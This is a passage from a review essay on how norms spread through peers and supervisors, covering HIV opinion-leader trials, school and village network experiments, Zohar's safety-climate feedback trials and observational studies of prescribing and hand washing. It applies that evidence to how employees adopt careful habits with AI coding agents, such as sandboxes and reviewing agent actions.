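The United States National Institute of Mental Health then paid for a far bigger test in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe. Between 2002 and 2007, the trial enrolled 18,147 people from food markets, wine shops, neighbourhoods, trade school dormitories and villages. Half of these places got trained opinion leaders. *Results of the NIMH collaborative HIV/sexually transmitted disease prevention trial* (NIMH Collaborative HIV/STD Prevention Trial Group, 2010) reports that risky behaviour fell by about a third whether or not a place had opinion leaders, and that new infections were about equally common in the two groups.

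The researchers suspected that they had helped the comparison group too much. Everyone in the trial could get condoms and treatment. Everyone also had tests, counselling and a 45-minute interview about their sexual habits three times in two years, according to aidsmap's *Popular opinion leaders add no benefit to intensive HIV prevention*. Repeatedly discussing one's own risks in detail may be a strong intervention in itself, leaving opinion leaders little to add. This explanation is plausible, and the fall in infections makes it less likely that people had merely learned to give the interviewers better answers. But the trial cannot confirm it, because no group had opinion leaders without the testing and counselling.

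Another possibility is that too few participants had much risk to reduce. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, summarised a later analysis of the Chinese markets, where only about 7% of vendors had reported unprotected extramarital sex at the start. Among vendors who already had a sexually transmitted infection when the trial began, 17% of those in markets with opinion leaders caught a new one within two years, compared with 30% in the other markets. Opinion leaders made no difference among vendors without an infection. The gap in the infected group is large, but the researchers looked at this subgroup after the main result had come out negative, and a search through enough subgroups will find some that look promising by chance.

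The programme's success may also depend on its setting. Kalichman found that the results from American gay bars had not been repeated in gay bars elsewhere or in other populations. In small American cities, a bar might be the only place for gay men to meet, so a few regulars could reach most of them.

In London, a version of the programme had no significant effect on behaviour. Kelly objected that the British projects had left out most of the core elements, so they had not tested his model. Elford, Bolding and Sherr (2004), in *Popular opinion leaders in London*, replied that they had designed their project around all nine elements and delivered seven. They had trouble recruiting opinion leaders, and those they recruited found it hard to start the conversations. Their reply is more convincing than Kelly's objection, at least for anyone who wants to use the method, because if popular people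 often refuse to take part or feel awkward raising the subject, an organisation that tries it will have the same trouble.

*Effect of a community popular opinion leader HIV/STI intervention* reports that participants in Peru expressed less stigma towards people with HIV one and two years later than the comparison group did, although the opinion leaders had not reduced sexual risk any further. *Reducing HIV-related stigma and discrimination in healthcare settings* describes a trial of a similar programme in 40 hospitals, half of which trained popular colleagues in four weekly sessions. A year later, staff in the hospitals that ran the training were less inclined to avoid patients with HIV. So trusted peers can probably shift an injunctive norm, but a change in attitude doesn't guarantee a change in conduct.

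Before recruiting opinion leaders to promote safe use of AI agents, a company could check whether someone already meets each employee twice a year to review which credentials their agents hold. If so, the five-country trial suggests that opinion leaders may add little. If not, which is probably more common, the American results are the closer comparison, though they are weak.

### Schoolchildren with no expertise at all

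Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016), in *Changing climates of conflict*, ran an experiment in 56 schools with 24,191 students. They mapped each school's social network, then, in randomly selected schools, invited a randomly selected group of 20 to 32 students to take a public stand against conflict. The average school had about 430 students, so the group made up roughly 5 to 7% of the students.

The researchers left the message to the students because they expected students to work out their school's norms by watching one another. "We wanted the message to come from the students themselves", Paluck told CNN (2016). The students listed the kinds of conflict they saw, wrote slogans about them and turned the slogans into posters, according to *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia*, which describes a programme modelled on this one.

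Schools with the programme recorded 25% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than control schools. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow gave the figure as 30% in the original article and later revised it in a *Correction*. Disciplinary reports are better evidence than a questionnaire because students did not fill them in, though they count only the conflicts that staff noticed and wrote down.

The researchers had picked the students by lot, so some groups included more "social referents", their term for students who attract an unusual amount of attention from others. The programme worked better in schools whose groups had more of them. Network analysis also suggested that these students spread the perception that conflict was less normal.

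The students were simply people whom others watched. They had no special skill in avoiding conflict, and the other students had no reason to think that they did. That is some evidence that attention alone can spread a norm. A team may therefore take its habits from the person its members watch most, who may not be its best engineer.

### Gossips and farmers

The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Arun Chandrasekhar, Esther Duflo and Matthew Jackson asked Indian villagers whom to tell if they wanted news to spread. In 213 villages in the state of Karnataka, they then gave out information about a chance to get a free mobile phone or some money. In some villages they told people the villagers had named, and in others they told randomly chosen people or people of high social status. Where at least one of the villagers' nominees heard the news first, it spread more than 65% further.

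In the second trial, researchers gave information about monthly vaccination camps to selected people in 521 villages in Haryana. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2017) reports that 22% more children were vaccinated each month in villages where nominees received the information than in villages where randomly chosen people did. The nominees were central in the village network, and they were not simply the people with the most friends or the most power. The researchers argue that villagers could identify these central people just by noticing whose news kept reaching them.

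Someone can be good at spreading news without being trusted about risk. Villagers risked nothing by believing news about a phone, and the date of a vaccination camp is a simple fact. People need more persuading to adopt a new way of working, and another trial tested whether they need to hear about it from more than one source.

The economist Lori Beaman and colleagues worked in 200 villages in Malawi to encourage pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold rainwater and are hard work to dig. They trained two farmers in each village. In some villages the government's agricultural adviser chose the two, as usual. In others the researchers chose them using a map of who knew whom. In one method, they assumed that farmers would adopt pit planting after hearing of it from one person. In another, they assumed that farmers needed to hear of it from two people, so they favoured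 pairs with acquaintances in common.

Using the map to choose which farmers to train led to more adoption than letting the adviser choose them. The pattern fitted a complex contagion, in which people adopt a practice only after more than one of their contacts has. If the trained farmers' contacts did not overlap enough, adoption could stall and stay low permanently.

Beaman's trial is the most direct test of whether one source is enough, and it suggests that for a laborious practice it often isn't. The farmers may have needed a second source to learn the technique rather than to feel entitled to try it, and the trial's main results don't separate the two explanations. Setting up a sandbox is similar to digging pits, since the work comes first and the benefit comes later and may go unnoticed. A company with two people willing to promote sandboxes would then do better to place both in one team,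 or in two teams that work closely together, than to place them far apart. The trial doesn't show whether auto-approve also needs a second source.

### Friends who are not experts

Sauvik Das and colleagues tested a different method on Facebook. They showed 50,000 users an announcement about three security features, such as an alert when somebody logs in from a new place. Some users saw a plain announcement, while others saw one of seven versions that mentioned friends who already used the features. The most effective version, which gave only the number of friends, led 37% more people to look at the features than the plain announcement did.

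The descriptive norm in the version about friends increased adoption overall, but only because it led more people to look at the features. Among people who looked, those who had seen that version were no more likely to turn a feature on than those who had seen the plain one.

In Das's experiment, nobody recommended anything and no expert was involved. Facebook already knew who used the features, so it could state the norm accurately, which few colleagues could do for their own team's use of agents. A company with usage records could do the same, but only a high number would help. Announcing that two of forty colleagues use a sandbox might persuade people that they can do without one. The experiment also promoted a setting that people turn on once, which is easier to promote than a habit like reading an agent's output every time.

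### How researchers chose the messengers

Flodgren and colleagues describe four established ways of finding opinion leaders:

1. Ask everybody. In the sociometric method, members of a group fill in a questionnaire about which colleagues are knowledgeable, good at teaching and humane, and the researchers count the nominations. Fourteen of the 24 medical trials did this, including the caesarean trial. In the seven that reported how many people replied, between 30 and 67% did.
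2. Ask a few people who know the group well. This is the informant method, and the bartenders in Biloxi are an example. Eight of the medical trials used something like it.
3. Ask people how influential they are themselves. One medical trial combined this with the informant method.
4. Watch the group at work. An independent observer notes whom people turn to. None of the medical trials relied on this.

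Different selection methods pick out different people, but no medical trial compared the methods, so Flodgren and colleagues could not tell whether the choice of method matters. The village and school experiments varied the method, and it mattered. In Karnataka, high-status people spread news less well than people the villagers nominated. In Malawi, the official's picks did worse than pairs chosen from the network. In the schools, students who attracted attention were more effective than the others.

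Choosing colleagues by rank did poorly in every trial that compared it with another method. Flodgren and colleagues also distinguish opinion leaders from "champions", whom management appoints. It is unclear whether champions influence their peers through respect or through management's authority. A company that names an "AI champion" in each department is therefore trying something the medical trials did not test.

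None of the trials isolated the effect of expertise. The medical questionnaires asked about knowledge together with other qualities, and the villagers and students chose people for reasons other than knowledge. No trial compared a popular person who knew the subject with an equally popular person who did not. Prestige bias would predict little difference in influence between the two.

### Recruitment and briefing

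The messengers in these trials knew their role, because researchers had recruited them and either told them what to pass on or, in the schools, asked them to work out their own message. In the Chinese markets, about a fifth of the vendors served as opinion leaders. They practised every day during their training, reported each week on how many conversations they had held, and returned every two months for support. The trials therefore test organised campaigns that use informal channels. A remark that a senior engineer makes while thinking about a database is unplanned and is not repeated many times.

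It isn't obvious whether a briefed messenger or an unguarded remark has more influence. A briefed messenger gives reasons, corrects mistakes and comes back to the subject. But listeners may discount what they hear if they know that somebody organised it, and Flodgren and colleagues cite a suggestion that opinion leaders become less influential when mail-outs, workshops or teaching rounds make their role formal. People tend to trust an unguarded remark because nobody seems to be trying to persuade them. The reviewers could not settle the matter, since 16 of the 24 medical trials did not describe how often the leaders talked to their colleagues. In three trials, the leaders never talked to colleagues about the practice and instead put their names to evidence summaries sent by fax.

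All of these trials also promoted practices that their organisers considered good, because no ethics committee would let researchers recruit respected doctors to promote careless ones. The size of the effect for careless practices is therefore unknown. It could well be larger, because many careless habits save time and most recommended ones take extra time. People in the comparison groups also kept making ordinary remarks to each other, so the trials measured only what a campaign added to the influence of everyday talk.

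A company of 10,000 people that followed the rule of training 15% of the population would have to train 1,500 employees. At four 90-minute sessions each, the training would take 9,000 working hours, not counting the time employees then spent talking to colleagues.

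## Trials that changed what supervisors say from day to day

Supervisors talk to their teams every working day, so an employer that wants to change what people hear about safety can start with them instead of recruiting hundreds of messengers. Dov Zohar, a management researcher at the Technion in Israel, and his colleagues tried this in several factories and a hospital. They measured what staff heard from their supervisors, showed the supervisors the results, and checked whether the teams then worked more safely. Many of the habits they wanted to change were time-saving shortcuts, like auto-approve.

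### What workers hear when safety and speed conflict

Nearly every company says that safety comes first, so workers learn more from what their supervisor does when safety and speed conflict. Zohar and Luria, whose model of safety climate rests on this idea, tested it in army field units. Units whose leaders chose safety over the mission more often had a better safety climate, and units whose leaders chose more consistently had members who agreed more closely about how much priority safety had.

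Workers look for these cues because careful work brings little reward in the short run. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, explained that people give immediate results too much weight and underrate the chance that a rare accident will happen to them. Gloves slow every job, and on most days the injury they guard against wouldn't have happened anyway, so leaving them off brings a small benefit on almost every shift. Turning off an agent's permission prompts, which are its requests for a person's approval, brings the same kind of small, regular benefit.

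A supervisor's reaction can be decisive because it is also immediate. Zohar (2016), in *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries*, reported that social recognition improved performance by 21% on average, compared with 23% for money. He argued that recognition works partly because people use it to predict later decisions about pay and jobs.

Workers can act only on what they understood, which may not be what the supervisor meant. In their 2014 article *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek therefore distinguished the message sent from the message received, and argued that only the received message can change a team's safety climate. Suppose a supervisor spends five minutes on the delivery date and adds "and work safely" as he leaves. He may believe that he stressed both, while his workers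 heard a deadline and took the remark about safety as a parting courtesy. Zohar and Polachek recommended connecting the two subjects, for instance by naming the safety rule that matters most for the job under discussion.

Zohar (2014), in *Supervisory Messages as Leverage for Safety Climate Improvement*, called safety messages "weak & transient", since much depends on what the speaker leaves out. The senior engineer who let her agent run on the shared screen said nothing about risk, but her junior colleague still formed an opinion about the risk.

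Zohar and Polachek used the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice. A company adopts a safety policy because the public, regulators or customers expect one, then keeps it from interfering with production. This can happen even when the employer is sincere. An employer may require people to review everything an agent writes but set deadlines that leave no time for reviewing, and staff will learn which requirement they can neglect.

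Zohar's evidence that decoupling is common came from 413 high-risk work groups in 41 manufacturing companies. Only 19% of their daily conversations were safety-oriented by the companies' own rules. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many work conversations have no reason to touch on safety. The share of unsafe behaviour is better evidence, but Zohar's slides are inconsistent about it, implying 34% in one place and stating 44% in another.

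Many surveys have linked safety climate to safer work. Zohar quoted a review of about 200 studies in which climate had a correlation of 0.53 with following safety rules and −0.24 with injuries. The correlation with injuries accounts for only about 6% of their variation. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that workers' perception of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of climate. The measured link was stronger when questionnaires also covered other subjects, and weaker when they left out parts of safety climate or when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Injuries can also affect climate ratings, since people who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably rate their workplace as less safe, but an experiment can avoid that problem.

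### Two private sessions with each supervisor

Zohar and Polachek ran their experiment at a plant that built steel and aluminium sections for large metal structures. The manufacturing division had 364 workers in 26 teams. They randomly assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to a control group. The manufacturing manager told all 26 supervisors that the project was meant to narrow the gap between the company's safety policy and practice on the shop floor.

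The trial had two cycles of six weeks. In the first three weeks of each cycle, students called workers' mobile phones at random times of the working day until they had reached seven to nine people in every team. They asked each worker only about the last conversation with the supervisor. Six questions covered safety, speed and teamwork, and the worker rated how important each matter had seemed to the supervisor, from 1 (low or none) to 3 (high). One of the safety items was "Made me feel that he cares about my safety".

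Over the next three weeks, a graduate student with about an hour's training visited each supervisor in the feedback group for 30 to 45 minutes. The student showed the supervisor a chart of his team's average ratings next to the average for the other supervisors in the group, and pointed out that workers may not hear what a supervisor thinks he has said. The supervisor then chose a target for each of the three ratings. The student offered no advice on how to reach the targets, and the company never saw the scores.

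All workers also filled in a questionnaire six to eight weeks before the trial and again six to eight weeks after it. At about the same times, two outside safety consultants inspected every team's work area. The consultants did not know the purpose of the study or which group each team was in.

The net difference in the table is the change in the feedback group minus the change in the control group. For the two message ratings, "before" and "after" mean the first and second rounds of phone calls.

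| Measure (scale) | Feedback group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety messages (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 | +0.73 |
| Speed messages (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 | −0.80 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Workers' own safety behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 | −0.29 |
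| Teamwork (1–5) | 2.92 → 3.44 | 2.67 → 2.71 | +0.48 |
| Outside safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 | +1.92 |

Before the feedback, workers in both groups thought their supervisor cared more about speed than safety. Afterwards, workers in the feedback group thought theirs cared far more about safety than speed. The second round of calls took place before the second session, so this reversal followed a single conversation of at most 45 minutes.

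The audit result is the strongest part of the trial, because the auditors had no stake in the answer and the net gain was more than one and a half times the usual spread between teams. The workers' reports about themselves are less reliable. In the control group, workers rated their own behaviour as safer at the end of the trial, while the auditors scored their work areas slightly lower. Zohar and Polachek suspected that the phone calls had made the control group think about safety. If so, the calls changed how these workers described their behaviour but had no visible effect on the hazards around them.

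The method also takes little time. The 13 supervisors spent a combined 13 to 20 hours in feedback sessions. In an organisation of 10,000 people with teams of the same size, about 700 supervisors would spend 700 to 1,100 hours in sessions. Even with the students' hours and the calls to workers added, the total would be far below the 9,000 hours needed to train 15% of the staff as opinion leaders.

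### Weak points in the trial

One supervisor randomly assigned to the feedback group refused to take part because he was about to retire. The researchers moved his team to the control group and drew another team to replace it. This broke the randomisation, and a supervisor close to retirement may have promoted safety less actively than others. But each group had 13 teams, so his team would have had to change by about 25 points on a ten-point scale to produce the audit gap on its own.

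A bigger worry is that all 26 teams worked in one plant, under one set of managers who backed the project. The supervisors in the control group also got no visits, so the trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of attention. On the other hand, supervisors from the two groups could talk to each other, which would have narrowed the gap between them.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The lowest possible rating for a message was 1, but the article gives average ratings for teamwork messages of 0.77 in the feedback group and 0.84 and 0.78 in the control group. Either the scale was not as described or the figures are wrong, so the table above omits them. The article reports that 313 workers filled in both questionnaires, but its table of questionnaire results lists 342. Zohar's later slides list 28 teams, not 26. None of this directly affects the audits, but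 it is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place of the message ratings.

The trial also ended early, because the company changed hands and Zohar and Polachek had to cancel the follow-up they had planned for a year later. Their only evidence on how long the effect lasted came from casual conversations, which suggested that some participants had kept it up. They reported no injury or production figures. A factory manager would want the production figures, given how sharply supervisors' talk about speed fell.

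### Earlier factories, with more pressure from above

Zohar had tried an earlier version of the method in a metal processing plant in 2002, in the only trial in this line of work that counted injuries. Supervisors of 18 groups received weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety, and their own managers told them that safety had high priority. The share of conversations that touched on safety rose from 9% to 58%, and minor injuries fell. Nothing changed in 18 control groups.

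Zohar and Luria then repeated it in an oil refinery, a pasta and baked goods plant, and a dairy plant, with 556 workers and 49 supervisors in all. Researchers visited twice a week and handed out a short form on which workers noted whether they had spoken with their supervisor in the past two hours and what about. On these visits they also watched for unsafe acts from a list that the plant's safety officers and managers had drawn up.

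The supervisors in these plants were under much more pressure than those at the metal structures plant. Every two weeks, each supervisor's boss told him how he ranked against his peers, showed approval or disapproval, and set a goal with him. Senior managers saw summaries. The feedback ran for three months, and the researchers kept observing for four more.

In the refinery's main section, the share of conversations that touched on safety rose from about 35% to 50% during the feedback and reached about 70% afterwards. Unsafe electrical work and movement fell from about 20% of observations to almost none. The baked-goods plant started from a much better position because a multinational with strict safety standards had recently bought a majority stake. Safety talk there still rose from 54% to 68%, and unsafe acts fell from 16% to nearly zero. At the dairy plant, safety talk rose from 15% to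 nearly 50%, but about 30% of observed acts were still unsafe at the end.

The dairy plant's weaker result is doubtful support for Zohar and Luria's theory. They counted it as support because supervisors there talked about safety less and workers behaved less safely. But in the refinery, unsafe acts had almost vanished by the end of the feedback period, when only about half of the conversations touched on safety, the level the dairy plant eventually reached. One of the other possible reasons they mentioned, that dairy managers put less pressure on their supervisors, fits the numbers better.

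The three studies also had no control groups. Zohar and Luria reported strong negative correlations between supervisors' talk and unsafe acts, but any two things that move in opposite directions for several months will be negatively correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Workers may also behave better when they see an observer twice a week, although the researchers discarded the first two weeks of observations to let people get used to being watched. The studies do suggest that the change can outlast the feedback. Supervisors in the refinery and the dairy plant talked about safety even more after the feedback stopped, and those in the baked-goods plant stayed at their new level.

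The habit that improved least was propping doors open at the dairy. Closed doors kept out noise and traffic, but a worker with a cart had to stop twice at each door, to open it and to close it, many times a day. At the end, doors were still propped open in about 40% of observations. Approving an agent's actions one by one is a similar chore, so it may be among the hardest habits to keep up through encouragement alone.

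### Smaller gains in health care

Zohar, Werber and colleagues (2017) tested the method in a hospital in Israel, where they randomly assigned 27 departments with 445 nurses. Head nurses in one group learned how their nurses had perceived their most recent conversations. Their messages about patient care increased by 16%, and messages that blamed nurses fell by 17%. Safety climate rose by 13% and caring behaviour towards patients by 17%.

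However, messages about following rules didn't change, and neither did workarounds, the shortcuts staff take around a rule to finish a task. This is the most discouraging result in the series for anyone thinking about agents, because auto-approving everything where the rules call for review is a workaround. The result doesn't contradict the theory, since the nurses heard no more about rules than before. But it suggests that head nurses found it easier to talk more warmly about patients than to insist on procedure.

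*Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (2018) describes a field experiment that Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn ran, without Zohar, in five Dutch care organisations. It addressed staff safety, including mental health, and combined three activities over six months. Senior managers visited the workplace every two months to talk informally with a few employees. Supervisors attended three half-day courses on leading for safety. Team members anonymously scored and discussed statements about their own norms online, for instance that everyone corrects a colleague who lifts incorrectly, and then met to talk over the results.

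Of 1,323 employees in 91 teams, 520 completed the questionnaires both before and after the programme. On a five-point scale, safety climate rose from 3.41 to 3.46 in the teams with the programme and fell from 3.36 to 3.28 in the others. The net difference of 0.13 is about a quarter of the gain at the metal structures plant, although the two studies used different questionnaires. More than half of it came from the decline in the control group. Bronkhorst and colleagues suggested that control staff, who got a safety survey and saw nothing come of it, may have concluded that their employer regarded safety as paperwork. If so, they inferred their employer's priorities from its conduct, as Zohar's theory describes.

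The supervisors' courses had no clear effect on what staff thought of their supervisors. Ratings of supervisors' commitment to safety fell in both groups, and the net difference of 0.06 was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers thought they might have measured too soon after the last course. The largest gain, 0.22, was in the team's own norms. Staff also did more voluntary safety work but reported no clear improvement in following the rules, which matches the result at the hospital in Israel.

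The experiment has its own flaws. One of the five organisations let supervisors volunteer instead of assigning teams at random, all the results are self-reported, and nobody can tell which of the three activities produced the effects. Members of the same team also disagreed so much that the researchers had to analyse them as individuals. This fits poorly with a theory that treats climate as something a team shares, though the disagreement may be real, since these carers spend most of the day with clients rather than each other.

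*The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) reports a randomised trial in which hospital executives visited some of 23 clinical units, once every four weeks for three visits, to ask staff what worried them about patient safety. The reported benefit was for nurses who took part in the rounds. Those nurses may already have cared more about safety, and random assignment does not rule out that explanation.

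Few other trials exist. *A systematic review of the safety climate intervention literature* (2019) noted little research on whether particular interventions work. The largest gains come from trials that Zohar led, so more trials led by other people would help.

### Whether an admired colleague could do the same

In Zohar's theory, supervisors' words matter because supervisors hand out rewards. They praise, criticise, assign shifts and influence promotions, so workers have good reason to watch them closely. A respected engineer with no staff of her own can offer praise, but it has less bearing on anyone's next pay rise. If the theory is right, her remarks should influence people less than a supervisor's, and the effect at the metal structures plant is a poor guide to what she could achieve.

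She may have more power than that suggests. In many software teams a senior engineer reviews her colleagues' code and can delay it, and managers ask her opinion of them. People may also follow her because they think she is right, whether or not she can reward them, which is how the theories of prestige and information cascades explain her influence. The trials can't separate these explanations, because every supervisor in them had authority and many presumably had their team's respect as well. To do so, researchers would have to give the same feedback to admired people who supervise nobody, and none of these trials did.

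Bronkhorst and colleagues gave some reasons to think peers matter at least as much as supervisors in certain workplaces. They cited a 2011 study by Fugas and others in which workers' beliefs about what their colleagues did predicted their own safety behaviour directly, while their beliefs about supervisors' norms did not. In a 2016 study of hand washing among nurses, other nurses' daily practice was a stronger cue than anything from managers. Both studies relied on what people perceived, so homophily and guesswork could account for part of the result. Still, it makes sense that supervisors would matter less where they rarely see the work, and nurses, carers and programmers all do much of theirs out of their manager's sight.

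Factory supervisors can also see whether a worker is wearing gloves, but an agent's permission settings are usually visible only to the person using it. A manager who hasn't used an agent may not know what to ask about, so the team hears about deadlines from the manager and about agents from the engineer. If the manager wants the work by Friday and the engineer lets her agent run unchecked, both messages favour speed. If the manager asks for care and the engineer visibly works without it, the team has to choose between following the manager, who controls the rewards, and the engineer, who understands the tool. None of these trials put workers in that position.

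## Observational records of who follows whom, from prescriptions to coding agents

A trial can test only influence that somebody plans, and nobody planned the senior engineer's remark about letting her agent run. Researchers study unplanned influence through records of ordinary behaviour, such as prescription files, notes from hospital rooms and software logs. These records are closer to everyday work than most trials, but they make it hard to tell why two colleagues did the same thing.

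Suppose a company's logs show that a junior colleague turned on auto-approve a week after a senior engineer did. The log entries would be the same whether or not he copied her. Perhaps both hate interruptions and joined a fast-moving team for that reason, so he would have turned it on anyway. Or perhaps their manager brought a deadline forward, and neither had time for permission prompts any more.

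Two people who hate interruptions and end up on the same team are an example of homophily. The deadline is a shared cause, which researchers also call environmental confounding. Colleagues work in the same surroundings, which affect them all. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates homophily with two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both were recently injured, and whose weight changes because of the injuries. Someone who knew about the friendship and the weights but not the injuries could easily conclude that one friend had influenced the other.

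Knowing who acted first is limited evidence of influence. In 2008 the economists Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher applied a common method for detecting influence to records of American teenagers, and found that acne, headaches and height appeared to spread between friends. Friends don't affect each other's height, so the method was detecting something other than influence. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, argued that the problem is general. To separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, researchers would have to measure every trait that both draws people together and affects what they do, and few data sets come close.

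Mistaking homophily for peer influence can produce a large error. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* cites an estimate by Sinan Aral and colleagues that homophily could account for at least half of the people who took up a social media app. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) matched users of an online network by their earlier choices and found that an analysis without this matching greatly overestimated peer influence. So when colleagues' habits are correlated, the influence between them may be half as strong as the raw correlation implies, or weaker.

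### The antibiotic that seemed to spread between doctors

For decades, the best-known evidence that professionals follow their colleagues came from a study of when doctors began prescribing tetracycline, then a new antibiotic. In the mid-1950s, interviewers for the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel asked doctors in four small Illinois cities to each name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three whose advice they sought. The researchers then searched prescription records to see when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Doctors whose contacts already prescribed it seemed to start sooner, and *Medical Innovation*, the 1966 book on the study, became a standard reference for the claim that new practices spread through social contagion.

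Later researchers reanalysed the data. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, concluded that contagion was not the dominant factor. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, argued that the data contained no good evidence of contagion at all, because earlier analyses had left out advertising.

Lederle, which launched the first tetracycline product in November 1953, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent sales representatives to doctors' offices. One representative said, "We swamped them with Achromycin", the product's brand name.

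Advertising can be mistaken for contagion because both build up over time. With each month, a doctor had seen more advertisements and had more colleagues who prescribed the drug. A model that includes the colleagues but not the advertisements attributes the effects of both to the colleagues.

Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the advertising pages in three medical magazines and added them to a model of each doctor's monthly chance of first prescribing tetracycline. They measured exposure to colleagues in four ways. Without advertising in the model, the odds of starting were two to three times as high for doctors with the most exposure as for doctors with none. Once advertising was included, the associations between exposure and prescribing became too weak to distinguish from chance on all four measures.

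The sociologist Max Weber observed that when a shower begins and people in the street all put up umbrellas, they are responding to the rain and not to each other. These doctors were similarly responding to advertising. A company that studies its own logs should therefore ask what else reached everybody in the month when agent use took off, such as a sales event, an email from the chief executive or a software update that changed the default settings.

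The reanalysis is more convincing as a criticism of the old evidence than as evidence that doctors did not influence each other. With advertising included, its four estimates of colleagues' influence range from about a third lower odds of starting to prescribe to 70% higher odds, so a moderate effect remains possible. The advertising measure was also the same for every doctor in a given month, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. But even without the advertising data, doctors with more prescribing colleagues were not noticeably more likely to start within any one month, and two earlier reanalyses had found much the same.

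The doctors' own accounts suggest that companies may have told them the drug existed and that colleagues may have helped some of them decide whether to adopt it. When asked what had first influenced them, 57% of the doctors named sales representatives and 7% named colleagues. But colleagues were the most common final source of information before a doctor adopted the drug, at 28%, compared with 5% for sales representatives. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that their model treats learning about a drug and judging it as one step, so heavy advertising could hide a weaker effect of colleagues.

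Tetracycline was also an easy choice. It resembled antibiotics that doctors already used, caused fewer side effects and worked quickly or not at all, so doctors could judge it from their own patients within days and had little reason to ask colleagues. Letting an agent run unsupervised is harder to judge, because it usually goes well and the rare failures can take months to discover.

### A riskier drug

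*Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) studied a drug that doctors had more reason to worry about than tetracycline. It treated a viral infection that, when chronic, can damage internal organs and kill. Doctors couldn't quickly see whether the drug was working, and an editorial in a leading journal had advised them to hold back until more was known about long-term use. Of the doctors who answered the survey, 35% prescribed it within 17 months, compared with 87% for tetracycline over the same length of time.

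The researchers surveyed doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, and asked each to name up to eight colleagues they discussed the disease with and up to eight they referred patients to. They had monthly prescription records for every doctor on their list, including those who hadn't answered. The drug's manufacturer told them how many sales calls it had made to each doctor. They compared doctors only with others in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone at once.

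After all that, some contagion remained, but only through how much of the drug a doctor's contacts prescribed. Ten more prescriptions a month among those contacts went with roughly 10% higher odds of starting. Whether the contacts had ever prescribed the drug, or had done so in the past month, made no measurable difference.

Iyengar and colleagues think the most likely reason is credibility. A doctor who prescribes a drug constantly has seen more of its effects and is acting on his own advice. That fits Henrich's idea that people believe those who back their words with conduct. If the same is true of coding agents, the people who use them most will have the most influence over a team's habits, and they may not know much about security.

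The study also found that two common ways of identifying opinion leaders, colleagues' nominations and doctors' ratings of their own influence, agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.32. Doctors whom colleagues frequently named started early and were as responsive to their contacts as anyone else. Doctors who rated themselves as influential were less responsive, and the effect of contacts was statistically clear only among the 43% who rated their own influence lowest. A company that asks for volunteers to promote safe use of agents may therefore attract people who overrate their influence and don't listen much.

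This is better evidence of influence than the tetracycline data, but it isn't conclusive. Only 65 of the 185 doctors in the analysis adopted the drug, and only one of three measures of contagion showed an effect. The researchers controlled for each doctor's number of patients and past prescribing of older drugs, but doctors who discuss cases with each other may be alike in ways that nobody measured.

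*The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, also found that both marketing and contagion affected adoption. It estimated the social multiplier, the extra effect that marketing gains when doctors influence each other, at about 11%. According to MSI, a marketing research institute, another study by Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Jeonghye Choi found evidence of two mechanisms, learning about a product's risks and benefits and pressure to conform. The junior colleague made both kinds of inference about the agent, concluding that the danger was small and that the team approved.

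### Washing hands in front of a senior colleague

Prescription records show what doctors prescribed, but not which of those decisions their colleagues saw. Of these records, those of hand washing come closest to the shared screen, because hand washing happens in front of whoever else is in the patient's room, and skipping it can put the patient at risk.

For *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003) had trained observers follow staff into patients' rooms at a Chicago hospital for a total of 45 hours. The staff did not know what the study was about. The observers recorded who was in the room and whether each person washed their hands after 721 occasions that called for it, such as touching a patient or taking off gloves. They ranked staff from senior doctors down to cleaners and porters.

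Staff washed their hands about 13% of the time when a higher-ranking person in the room had not washed, and about 39% of the time otherwise. Compared with people who had entered a room alone, those with a senior colleague who didn't wash had about 80% lower odds of washing. Those with a peer who didn't wash had about 60% lower odds, though that result is borderline.

The senior person did not need to say anything. But a shared cause could produce the same pattern, since an emergency gives everyone in the room the same reason not to wash their hands. The observers also didn't record names, so a careless group that did its rounds together could appear in the data several times. The researchers dealt with some of this by adjusting for glove use, the type of contact and the building, and staff with a senior colleague or a peer who hadn't washed still had 60% lower odds of washing.

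Lankford and colleagues were surprised to find that staff were no more likely to wash their hands when a senior colleague did than when they were alone. They concluded that role models have the most influence when they set a bad example. If that held for AI agents, a careful expert could not make up for a careless one.

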